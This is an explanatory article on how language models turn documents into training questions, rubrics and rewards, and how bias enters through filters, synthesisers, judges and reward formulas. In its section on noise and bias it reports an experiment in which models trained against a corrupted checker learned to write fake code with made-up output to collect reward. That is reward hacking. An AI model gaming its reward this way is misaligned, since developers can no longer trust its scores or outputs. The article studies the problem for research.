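# Rubrics and questions written by language models from source documents, and the biases they inherit

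## What it means to make questions, rubrics and rewards from documents

A language model can read a web page, a textbook chapter or a research paper and use it to write a question, an answer, and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading other answers. Developers use these to compare models and to train them. In training, the grade an answer gets becomes a reward, and the model learns to write answers that get higher rewards. Data made this way can inherit bias from the model that writes the questions and rubrics, which has preferences and makes mistakes, and from the documents, which cover some subjects and points of view much more fully than others.

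The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This worked best where a program could do the scoring, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3, and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with a key, or runs generated code against tests. This check costs little to run and needs no human annotator, but it needs a key, and nobody has one for medical advice or a legal opinion, where an answer can be right in one respect and dangerous in another.

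Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed rubrics as a middle way between right-or-wrong checks and human comparisons of pairs of answers. They pointed out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion of weight one. Writing rubrics is expensive, however. For *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts write reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions on Chinese law, with three experts annotating each question. This cost about $154,000, or $177 a question, and the finished benchmark has 649 questions. In medicine, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, put the cost at about $29.50 for a rubric written by a clinician and $0.02 for one written by a language model. The comparison is somewhat biased in the model's favor, since the clinicians' rubrics had to pass a validation test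 and the model's did not, and the company whose product the rubrics graded paid for the study. But the gap is more than a thousandfold, so it would still be large after considerable correction. At the clinicians' price, 100,000 rubrics would cost about three million dollars.

Documents, by contrast, are plentiful. In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that reinforcement learning datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than the text collections from which models first learn to predict words. They turned such text into 1.2 million training examples with short, checkable answers. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that turns unverifiable internet text into tasks that a program can check.

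Question generation and rubric-based training developed separately before they were combined. Programs that turned sentences into questions mostly used hand-written rules until Du, Shao and Cardie (2017), in *Learning to Ask*, trained a neural network to do the whole job for reading-comprehension passages. *Neural Question Generation from Text* (2017) made a similar attempt and mentioned a large supply of question-answer pairs as a possible benefit. Kumar, Boorla and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Reading Comprehension by Generating Question and Answer Pairs*, built a system that picked the answer as well as writing the question. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used language models to write whole sets of test questions about model behaviour, working from instructions instead of documents. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language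 Models*, also date the start of rubric training to 2022, with Constitutional AI, which applies one fixed list of written principles to every question. In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues, among others, began using rubrics written for each question as rewards, but their questions came from existing collections. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, combined question generation and rubric training in a pipeline that writes the question, answer and rubric together from raw documents.

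### The four roles

These pipelines have four roles. The *synthesiser* is the language model that reads a *source document* and writes the question, the reference answer or the rubric. The full collection of documents is the *source corpus*. A *filter* selects the documents worth reading, and later the written items that are sound enough to keep. The *policy* is the model being trained, which produces answers and learns from the rewards. The *judge* is another language model, which checks whether each answer meets each criterion during training.

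One model can fill more than one role. In ARES, a Gemini model screens the documents and writes the items, a Claude model checks the items, and two Qwen models of different sizes serve as judge and policy.

In symbols, the synthesiser maps a document *d* to a question *q*, a reference answer *a\** and a rubric *R*:

*d* → (*q*, *a\**, *R*)

The question has to be self-contained, meaning it can be understood and answered without *d*, because the policy never sees *d*. The reference answer should be based on what *d* states. The rubric is a list of criteria *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ with weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ. Weights are positive for things a good answer contains and negative for faults. In the basic scheme, the judge sees only the question, the answer and the criteria, so if the synthesiser misread *d*, the judge can't catch the error by checking *d*.

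### From rubric to reward

For an answer *y*, let *J*(*q*, *y*, *c*) be the judge's verdict on one criterion: 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the sum, over all criteria, of weight times verdict:

reward(*q*, *y*) = *w*₁ × *J*(*q*, *y*, *c*₁) + *w*₂ × *J*(*q*, *y*, *c*₂) + … + *w*ₙ × *J*(*q*, *y*, *c*ₙ)

Take an invented example. From a first-aid leaflet a synthesiser writes the question "My nose has just started to bleed. What should I do?" and four criteria. An answer earns 6 points for telling the person to pinch the soft part of the nose for at least ten minutes, 2 for telling them to lean forward, and 2 for telling them to get medical help if the bleeding does not stop. It loses 4 points if it tells them to tilt the head back, which sends blood down the throat. The policy produces four answers, A to D, and the judge returns these verdicts:

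| Answer | Pinch (+6) | Lean forward (+2) | Get help (+2) | Tilt back (−4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | +1.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | +0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −1.4 |

Answer C, for instance, earns 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 − 4 × 1 = 2.

The formula varies between papers. Gunjal and colleagues divide the sum by the total of the weights, and they word faults positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that an answer gains points by avoiding them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, weight all criteria equally and score an answer by the fraction it meets. They also point out that, in all these versions, an answer loses no points for failing a criterion that the rubric omits. The nosebleed rubric does not mention blood-thinning medicine, so an answer that overlooks it can still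 score the full 10 points.

The last column of the table holds the number that training actually uses. A reward of 4 may be good on one question and poor on another, so the algorithm compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, credits this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, to the DeepSeekMath paper. It also explains the saving: older methods kept an extra network in memory to estimate how good an answer ought to be, and here the average of the group takes its place. For *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the *group-relative advantage* of answer *i*, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it, is

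*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The four rewards have a mean of 3, and they lie 7, 1, −1 and −7 points from it. The squares of those distances add up to 100, a quarter of which is 25, so the standard deviation is 5 and the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The exact values depend on how one computes the standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises. Dividing the 100 by three instead of four, as statisticians often do for samples, gives 5.77, and the advantage of A drops to 1.21.

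Training makes answer B slightly more likely even though it never mentions pinching the nose, the main treatment, because the rest of the group is weak. Adding the same number to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change these advantages, so dividing by the total of the weights has no effect on them. The division does matter in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which, as Gupta and Joshi note, leaves out the standard deviation. If all the answers earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

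### Noise and bias

Rewards contain errors because judges misread answers and synthesisers choose odd weights. The harm depends heavily on the pattern of the errors. Suppose a judge's mistakes move the reward on each item by about 4 points, up or down at random. These random errors are *noise*, and averaging reduces them. Over 10,000 items, the typical error in the average is smaller by a factor of 100, the square root of 10,000, which leaves 0.04 points. Now suppose the rubrics also give long answers one undeserved point. The average for long answers will be one point too high whether there are 10,000 items or ten million. This second kind of error is *bias*, which is tied to some feature of the question or the answer, so more data does not remove it.

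Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the same distinction on automatic checkers. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is known, and deliberately corrupted the checker. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 per cent slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Then they had the checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy in one set of runs ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a clean checker. The share of wrong answers that a checker accepts at the start of training was a poor predictor of such collapses, because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers the error.

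Noisy rewards can still make training less effective. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks and reports a peak score of 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5 per cent of good answers and accepted 5 per cent of bad ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, report that one Qwen model scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, against 75.9 per cent without errors, while a Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent. Errors average out over many items, and a training run with a limited budget may end before that happens.

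All of these experiments tested checkers for mathematics or code, mostly with artificial errors. Extending their results to rubrics that a model wrote from documents is a fairly safe inference, because averaging works the same way whatever caused the error. Bias in a rubric can be as subtle as a tendency to set small penalties. If the synthesiser in the nosebleed example had set the penalty for the fault at −1 instead of −4, the rewards would have been 10, 4, 5 and −1, and training would have favoured answer C, which gives harmful advice, over answer B.

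### Which items reach the training set

Bias can also enter before anyone grades an answer, through the choice of what the questions are about. Call a *kind* any class of material that one cares to count, such as drug treatment or care at home. For kind *k*, let *s* be its share of the source corpus, *f* the chance that a document of that kind passes the document filter, *g* the chance that the synthesiser writes an item of that kind from it, and *v* the chance that the item passes validation. The kind's share of the training items is then proportional to the product of the four:

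share of kind *k* ∝ *s*ₖ × *f*ₖ × *g*ₖ × *v*ₖ

To get the share itself, one divides the product by the sum of the products for all kinds. An invented medical corpus, half of it about drug treatment and half about care at home, shows how quickly modest differences build up:

| Kind | Share of corpus | Passes filter | Synthesiser writes such an item | Passes validation | Product | Share of training items |
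|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.288 | 70% |
| Care at home | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.126 | 30% |

No stage favours drug treatment by more than a factor of one and a half, yet an even corpus yields a training set with more than twice as many items on drug treatment as on the alternative. A developer who carefully balances the corpus settles only one of the four numbers, each treatment's share of the documents. The other three, the chances of passing the filter, of getting written and of passing validation, depend on models.

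The formula is simplified in two ways. If the synthesiser writes several items from one document, *g* is the average number of items instead of a chance. A document of one kind can also lead to an item of another kind, as when an article on nursing a parent at home leads to a question about the dose of a painkiller. Allowing for this means replacing *g* with a table that has a row for each kind of document and a column for each kind of item, then adding up the contributions to each column.

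Published figures seldom separate the factors. Li and colleagues, for example, report an overall retention rate of 71.6 per cent for ARES. The pipeline could produce that rate by treating every kind of item alike, or by keeping nearly all the items on drugs and dropping most of those on home care. Distinguishing between these cases requires a count of each kind of item at each stage.

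## How a model turns a document into a question

Developers who build question sets from documents mostly work in the same order. They choose documents, discard the poor ones, label the rest by topic and intended reader, and have a model write a question and an answer from each. Then they remove questions that depend on the document, check the answers, and delete duplicates and anything that overlaps with published tests. An invented web page can serve as an example:

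> Home | Shop | Visit us. Last spring our volunteers repaired the pendulum clock in the mill tower. It had been losing about eight seconds a day in summer, because its brass rod grew longer in the warmth and a longer pendulum swings more slowly. We replaced the brass with Invar, an alloy of nickel and iron that hardly expands, and the clock now keeps time to within a second a day.

### Choosing, filtering and labelling documents

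Cen and colleagues began Webscale-RL with about a million documents: web pages, Wikipedia articles, mathematical texts and code. They used simple rules to remove the obviously bad ones. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then read the rest and discarded pages that were mostly menus and footers, and fragments that lacked the context needed to verify an answer. It would probably discard a page of opening times, but it would keep the mill page, whose menu is only a few words long.

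Some filters are much stricter. For the dataset in *NATURAL REASONING* (2025), researchers at Meta and New York University had a language model score web documents for completeness, technical depth, correctness and reasoning. They kept only documents with a high degree of reasoning, such as those with full marks for both depth and reasoning. The mill page would probably fail because it explains only one cause and one effect. A filter like this can also shape later datasets. In *SPICE* (2025), Liu, Jin and colleagues sampled passages at random, but half of their 20,000 documents came from the NaturalReasoning collection, which a model had already filtered for reasoning.

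In Webscale-RL's labelling stage, which discards no documents, GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, assigns each surviving document a domain and up to three *personas*, meaning kinds of reader who might be interested in it. The domain determines which sample questions the synthesiser is given, and the persona sets the question's point of view. The mill page might get the domain "engineering" and the personas "clock restorer" and "physics student". Each persona gets its own question, so one document can produce up to three. This helps explain how a million documents, some of which were discarded, became 1.2 million pairs.

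### Writing a question that stands alone

The synthesiser now receives the document, its labels and the sample questions, and returns a question with a reference answer. The Webscale-RL prompt requires both to come entirely from the document and the answer to be short and easy to verify. Cen and colleagues point out that this makes the job easier, since the synthesiser only has to find a fact, not solve a problem. NaturalReasoning gives its synthesiser, Llama-3.3-70B, the more demanding task of composing new questions that need not appear in the document. A second prompt is used to check whether the document supports a correct answer. Of the 2.8 million questions, 81.68 per cent got a reference answer this way, and the others stayed in the dataset without one. About half of the questions have reference answers of ten words or more, which a program can't easily check.

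Suppose the synthesiser's first question about the mill page is "Which alloy did the volunteers use for the new rod?", with the answer "Invar". The answer is correct, and anyone with the page could find it. But the policy can't identify the volunteers or the rod without the page, so the question fails the self-containment test.

Developers mostly try to prevent this through the prompt. Liu and colleagues forbid phrases such as "according to the text" and tell the model to put all necessary context into the question. In a guide to making science questions from web passages, NVIDIA also tells the model not to refer to the passage. *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a set of questions about biomedical research, adds a filter for phrases like "this study". No such list would catch the question about the volunteers, because it contains none of the forbidden phrases.

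A question can also depend on its document even when the wording doesn't show it. A sample question in *PaperSearchQA* asks for the most effective drug against nerve damage from oxaliplatin, a cancer medicine, and the listed answer is "duloxetine". The question seems complete, but "most effective" depends on which drugs a study compared, and an abstract about other drugs could support another answer. Catching this requires checking the question without the document. The checking prompt in Webscale-RL supplies the document and does not ask whether the question makes sense without it. Li and colleagues do check in ARES whether questions are self-contained.

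The second candidate is "Does a pendulum clock with a brass rod run slow in summer?", with the answer "Yes". It needs no document and the answer is correct, but a policy can guess it half the time without any knowledge of clocks. Training then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before the guess. For this reason *PaperSearchQA* rules out yes-or-no answers. Webscale-RL checks for *leakage* and rejects questions that give away their own answers, but a question can be easy to guess without leaking anything. One of the two sample questions that Cen and colleagues print is whether a Canadian bank belongs to the national deposit insurance scheme, and the answer is yes.

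A third candidate does better: "Which alloy of nickel and iron do clockmakers use for pendulum rods because it hardly expands in warm weather?" The policy can answer this without the page, and there is no short list of options to guess from. However, the page describes only one repair, and the synthesiser generalised from it to all clockmakers. The generalisation happens to be true, but making a question self-contained often means adding something the document does not contain, and each addition could be wrong.

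### Checking answers and removing duplicates

The checker receives the document, the question and the proposed answer. Webscale-RL again uses GPT-4.1-mini for this step, and discards any pair whose answer the document does not support or whose question leaks the answer. The mill question passes both checks. A correct answer can still lose its reward later if the policy words it differently from the reference answer, so *PaperSearchQA* has GPT-4.1 list synonyms for every reference answer. For Invar, the list might include the technical name FeNi36.

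The remaining questions are compared with the rest of the dataset and with published tests. The NaturalReasoning pipeline finds duplicates by *min-hashing*, a fast way to estimate how much wording two texts share, and removes questions whose overlap with another exceeds 0.55. This catches small variations in wording, but it would miss the question "What metal keeps a pendulum clock accurate in summer because its length barely changes with heat?", which tests the same fact about Invar as the earlier clock question. If each word counts once, the two questions share 3 of their 32 distinct words, an overlap of 0.09. A fact that appears on many web pages can therefore enter the training set many times in different words.

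The same pipeline discards any question that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed roughly 700 questions, or 0.026 per cent of the dataset. Little of the text was therefore copied word for word, but the dataset could still contain paraphrased test questions. Cen and colleagues also remove overlaps with their tests, using a standard software package.

### Four designs compared

The pipelines differ most in how they get an answer that a program or a judge can check. *Webscale-RL* extracts short facts. *SPICE* uses one model both to write and to answer the questions. *Golden Goose* removes part of a passage and offers several options for filling the gap. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds questions that require several documents.

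| Design | Synthesiser | Questions | Model trained | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webscale-RL | GPT-4.1 | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-3B | Average of 7 tests rises from 47.6 to 52.1 |
| SPICE | The model being trained | Written during training from 20,000 documents | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of 11 tests rises from 35.8 to 44.9 |
| *Golden Goose* | GPT-5 | 0.7 million, plus 180,000 on cybersecurity | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average of 15 tests rises by 2.27 points |
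| TRACE | Not named in the account of the pipeline | Number not given there | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Score on one search test rises from 7.2 to 35.6 |

The models and tests differ, so the sizes of the gains don't rank the designs.

In Webscale-RL, Cen and colleagues trained a model on 150,000 of their questions. They compared it with models that were trained further to predict the text of the source documents, in some cases after another program had cleaned it up. The best of these averaged 48.7, against 52.1 for the model trained on questions. The largest gain was on a set of mathematics problems, where the score rose from 47.6 to 58.0. None of the comparison models received reinforcement learning on questions from elsewhere, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the training method.

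Cen and colleagues also report that their method matches continued training on documents with up to 100 times fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). For reinforcement learning, they count the tokens in the documents from which the questions were written, but not the 16 answers of up to 2,560 tokens each that the model writes for every question during training. The figure therefore measures the reduction in source text, and the reduction in computation must be smaller.

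**SPICE.** Liu and colleagues have their model write a question with the document in view, and then answer it eight times without the document. The question can be multiple-choice with four options, or it can call for a number, an expression or a short phrase. As the answering model, it earns 1 for each answer that matches the reference and 0 for the others. As the question writer, it earns a reward that depends on how often those answers match. If *p* is the share of matching answers, their variance is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), and the writer's reward is

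reward = exp(−(*v* − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half, so the reward is highest for questions that the model gets right half the time:

| Matching answers out of 8 | 0 or 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's reward | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A question in the wrong format earns −0.1. As the model improves, old questions become too easy to earn much, so the writer has to produce harder ones. Early in training, its question for a passage about the solar system was about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. A later question for the passage was about the distance from an imaginary planet to its star, which the solver had to calculate from the proportions of an eclipse. When Liu and colleagues gave questions from later versions of the writer to a fixed early version of the solver, the solver's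 success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent.

The difficulty that the reward favours affects the results. A reward that keeps rising with the failure rate gave an average of 40.7, against 44.9 for the formula above. A simpler reward that also peaks at a failure rate of one half reached 43.6, so most of the benefit seems to come from favouring questions of medium difficulty. Using the documents also helped. In a separate comparison, training reached 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them.

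But a question can have a match rate of one half without being suitably hard. A yes-or-no question that the model answers by guessing at random has the same expected rate, and so does a question with a wrong reference answer if the model makes the same mistake half the time. Random guessing among four options gives two matches out of eight on average, which earns 0.82. The writing prompt tells the model to solve its own multiple-choice question and to rework the options if a student could guess the right one, but the model that wrote the question decides whether a student could. In the formula, a question is valid if it has the right format, even if its reference answer is wrong.

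*Golden Goose* uses GPT-5 to make multiple-choice questions from text that no program can grade, such as a mathematical proof from a forum or a long textbook explanation. GPT-5 removes several consecutive steps and writes wrong alternatives to them in a similar style. The policy sees the passage with its gap and picks an option, and a program checks the choice. Self-containment is less of a problem because the passage is part of the question. When the source is a messy web page, GPT-5 first extracts or summarises a useful passage, and returns nothing if it finds none.

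With three options, the model being tested could often find the answer by spotting flaws in the other two, without working out the missing steps. With nine, over 70 per cent of the mathematics tasks produced a mix of right and wrong answers, which group-relative training needs. When the researchers removed the options and asked the model to write the missing text, it failed every time on over 83 per cent of the tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the start. For the cybersecurity tasks, which came from web pages, the researchers also discarded any question that the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts.

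The reference answer is safe in one respect, since it comes straight from the text. The alternatives are riskier because they are counted as wrong only because GPT-5 intended them to be. In the paper's programming example, one option counted as wrong reserves space for five memory addresses where the program needs space for five integers. On an ordinary computer that is more than enough space, so the program would run, but a policy that chose this option would still lose its reward.

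The main experiment started from a model that had stopped improving on an older set of checkable tasks. Further training on the old tasks alone lowered its average score by 0.79 points, while adding the new tasks raised it by 2.27. The run with the new tasks had a slight advantage because it lasted 270 steps, compared with 156 for the other. In cybersecurity, 100 steps of training raised the average score on three tests from 74.55 to 78.99, but most of the gain came from one test.

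**TRACE.** Tao and colleagues needed questions that a single search could not answer, to train models that search a document collection over many steps. Their pipeline takes one document and retrieves others on related subjects. A language model then writes several candidate questions, each with an answer and a chain of reasoning that cites its sources. Every candidate follows one of five templates, such as finding the one person who meets conditions stated in different documents. The model must also disguise some details, by replacing names with descriptions or making dates less precise, so the searcher can't just type in a name.

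A program first checks that the reasoning cites at least two sources. A language model then rejects candidates that a single document could answer, that contain their own answer, or that cite a document they don't need. Rejected candidates go back, with the reason, to the model that wrote them, which can try again a limited number of times. When a candidate passes, a separate call to a language model answers the question from the sources without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ by more than small variations in wording, the pipeline discards the question. It keeps the remaining candidate with the highest score, which rewards longer reasoning and more sources.

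Some questions with easily guessed answers still get through. One asks how many of the two sisters are mentioned in a certain sentence, so the answer can only be 0, 1 or 2. Another asks how many of three women have a given surname.

Part of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6 in the table comes from the paper's main subject, a new way of giving credit to individual search steps. Training on the same questions with the standard method, which uses an ordinary reward, raised the score to 30.0. That accounts for about 23 of the 28 points gained.

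### When two models agree

TRACE has the strictest answer check of the four designs because it hides the proposed answer from the checker. A checker that sees the answer, as in Webscale-RL, may accept it because it looks plausible. Hiding the answer does not help catch mistakes that both models would make independently.

Suppose the synthesiser writes 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. The checker finds the right answer to 810 of the 900 good items, and the pipeline keeps those. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the synthesiser's, it will seldom reach the same wrong answer, perhaps on 2 of the 100 bad items. The pipeline then keeps 812 items, and about 0.2 per cent of them are wrong. But if the two models misread documents in similar ways, the checker might repeat the synthesiser's mistake on 60 of the bad items. The pipeline then keeps 870 items, and discarding the other 130 has only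 reduced the error rate from 10 per cent to 6.9. The remaining errors are mostly ones the models share, so they bias the results in the same direction and don't average out.

Related models are more likely to share mistakes, which is a reason to be wary of checking GPT-4.1's work with GPT-4.1-mini. In ARES the writer and the checker come from different companies, which should help, although such models still learn from much of the same web text. In the extreme case, a model checks itself. Liu and colleagues cite R-Zero, a method that uses no documents, in which a model writes questions and treats its own most common answer to each as correct. The accuracy of those answers fell from 79 to 63 per cent over a few rounds of training.

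Models may also agree that a question is good when people rate it lower. Three models rated the NaturalReasoning questions from 0 to 10, and at least two of them gave 7 or more to 93 per cent of the questions. One of the three was a Llama model, like the one that wrote the questions. Two human experts gave a random sample of 100 questions an average score of 6.45. If the experts had given 93 of those questions 7 or more, the average would have been at least 6.51, even with zeros for the rest. But the experts agreed with the models that these questions were better than those in the other datasets, so the models' ratings were more useful for comparing datasets than for deciding how many questions were good.

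Even a perfect checker can only confirm that an answer follows from its sources. If the mill's website had named the wrong alloy, the synthesiser would have copied the mistake, and a second model checking the answer against the same page would have marked it correct.

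## How a model turns a document into a rubric

A question with a one-word answer needs only an answer key, but for an answer several paragraphs long, the model writing the rubric also has to decide what the answer should contain, based on what it has read.

Gunjal and colleagues gave their synthesisers a question and a reference answer, but no document. *RESEARCHQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used reference answers that a model had condensed from survey articles, which review the research on a topic. In ARES, the synthesiser reads a web document and writes the question, answer and rubric together, which Li and colleagues call co-generation. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) does the same with technical documents, and also shows the judge the source passage.

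| Pipeline | What the rubric writer reads | Criteria per question | What the judge reads besides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Question and reference answer | 7.5 on average | Question and rubric |
| Yifei and colleagues | Question, with or without a reference answer | About 7.5 on average | Rubric |
| Li and colleagues | Document | 10.9 on average | Question and rubric |
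| Bhattarai and colleagues | Document | 5 to 10 | Question, rubric and source passage |

### Writing criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. They prompted the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, in four categories. Essential facts get a weight of 5, important reasoning 3 or 4, optional extras 1 or 2, and pitfalls −1 or −2. For training, the researchers replaced these numbers with one fixed weight per category. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, instead of the score being a weighted sum of the criteria.

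The prompt also requires criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up, so the synthesiser has to write the medical or scientific fact into the criterion. This seems to make judges more consistent. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which builds rubrics from model answers instead of documents, compared criteria that contain the necessary facts with criteria that only require an answer to be "accurate". Agreement between judges averaged 0.72 on the criteria with facts and 0.61 on the vaguer ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were the vaguer kind.

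Some reference answers contain too little information to support a rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The model o3-mini wrote seven criteria for this question, but only one restates the reference answer. The others come from the question and the model's own knowledge. One criterion gives 4 of the 24 positive points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", which is not a word (the question presumably meant emulsifiers), so an answer that pointed out the mistake could lose those points.

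In one medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units, then recommends about 150 as a cautious start without showing where the 150 comes from. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion, so an answer that recommended a different cautious dose would fail that criterion.

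The synthesiser's prompt describes the reference answer as only a guide that may not be exhaustive. Other prompts give the reference answer more authority. The one in *RubricHub* (2026) describes it as "authoritative context" and includes an instruction to penalise answers that fall short of its quality.

Even so, reference answers helped. On HealthBench, a medical test graded with criteria written by doctors, the policy scored 35.9 when the synthesiser had seen reference answers and 32.0 when it had not. Having the judge compare each answer with the reference answer, without a rubric, gave 31.7.

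### Writing criteria from survey articles

A survey article offers more guidance than a single answer because its author has already decided which findings in a field matter. Yifei and colleagues collected 54,000 survey articles and selected sections from them with at least three citations. GPT-4.1-mini outlined each section as a tree of questions with supporting sentences, then wrote a question and a reference answer from the outline and the text. The same model rated how well each question stood alone and how much experts' answers would vary, and the researchers discarded questions with poor ratings. This left 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with 160,000 criteria.

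GPT-4.1-mini wrote the criteria with three prompts. The information prompt produced criteria about particular findings or comparisons, the depth prompt produced criteria about explanations, and the citation prompt produced criteria that required a reference to a certain paper. For each question, the researchers sampled four information criteria, two depth criteria and two citation criteria. They made one set using the reference answer and another from the question alone, so the survey influenced the rubric only through the reference answer. The model then merged the two sets, removed duplicates and kept the eight criteria it ranked highest. The pipeline also dropped criteria that cited papers it couldn't find in Google Scholar. About 61 per cent of the criteria in the final rubrics came from the set based on reference answers.

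Thirty-one researchers, most of them doctoral students, rated the criteria. They thought that 84 to 86 per cent deserved at least a sentence in an answer, whether the criteria were written with or without the reference answer. But criteria written from the question alone were more often empty, unclear or wrong (11 per cent), and some named papers that do not exist. GPT-4.1-mini could apparently identify what mattered in these fields without the source but needed it to get the details right. Almost half of the raters worked on language processing, however, and a model may be worse at identifying what matters in fields with a smaller presence on the web.

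The best of 18 systems fully met only about 11 per cent of the citation criteria, compared with roughly half of the other criteria. Some of these failures must be real gaps, but two experts can support the same point with different papers, and a system gets credit only for citing the papers named in the rubric.

Yifei and colleagues compared answers that cited the source survey with answers from the same system that didn't. Those that cited it scored about 1.1 points higher on average, and for 5 of the 13 systems they scored lower. If the criteria depended heavily on the survey, the average gap should have been much larger. This is some evidence that the criteria tested knowledge of the field rather than of one article, although a system can cite a survey without using it much. The result may not extend to ordinary web pages, whose authors seldom try to cover everything important about a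 subject.

These rubrics have no negative criteria, so an answer can gain points by including more and loses none for padding. When the researchers removed a 250-word guideline, the best system's answers grew from 267 to 1,431 words and its score rose from 76.2 to 85.3.

### How ARES writes its rubrics

Li and colleagues took documents amounting to about 100 million tokens from two public collections of web text and one of PDFs. Their pipeline has six stages:

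1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, keeps documents with concrete facts that could separate right answers from wrong ones. The prompt excludes advertising, vague material and content with disputed facts.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, assigns each document one of ten domains and up to three personas.
3. Gemini writes each item in a single response. A simple question gets 4 to 6 criteria, a medium one 6 to 10, and a complex one 10 to 15.
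4. Claude checks the question for self-containment and leakage, and the answer against the document.
5. A validator checks that the rubric has enough criteria, valid weights and at least some negative criteria.
6. The pipeline converts the items into a format for training and removes duplicates and overlaps with the tests.

These stages kept 71.6 per cent of the material, which came to 101,847 items with 1.1 million criteria, 26 per cent of them negative. The weakest point is the check on the criteria. Li and colleagues write that validation covers whether the rubric includes the question's main requirements, but the checking prompt they print is about the question and the answer. It does not include a check on whether a criterion would be fair to someone who had not read the document.

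In their sample item from medicine, an answer earns 10 points for identifying the herpes virus HSV-1 and 8 for environmental triggers, and loses 10 for leaving out the distinction between arginine and lysine, two amino acids. In group-relative training, taking 10 points from answers that omit a fact has the same effect as giving 10 points to answers that include it, because the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant. The amino acid distinction therefore counts as much as the virus, and counts for more if the rubric also rewards mentioning it.

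Some negative criteria penalize missing facts, so a high share of negative criteria doesn't mean that the rubrics catch many false statements. It is also hard for a model to predict which mistakes other models will make. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2.

### What training on ARES achieved

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these items, sampling eight answers per question and using Qwen3-32B as the judge. They compared the result with four other ways of training the same model. *Documents* is further training to predict the text of the ARES source documents. *NaturalReasoning* and *ARES answers* are fine-tuning to imitate reference answers from those datasets. *Right or wrong* is reinforcement learning on short answers, following Webscale-RL.

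| Test | Documents | NaturalReasoning | Right or wrong | ARES answers | ARES rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge) | 46.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 | **50.6** | 49.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3 | 81.5 | 84.9 | 85.7 | **87.0** |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 32.3 | 32.9 | 33.5 | 31.1 | **34.8** |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 61.4 | **63.2** |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 35.0 | 32.9 | 36.1 | 35.8 | **41.5** |
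| WritingBench (writing) | 37.0 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.1 | **38.2** |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 39.4 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 46.4 | **54.9** |
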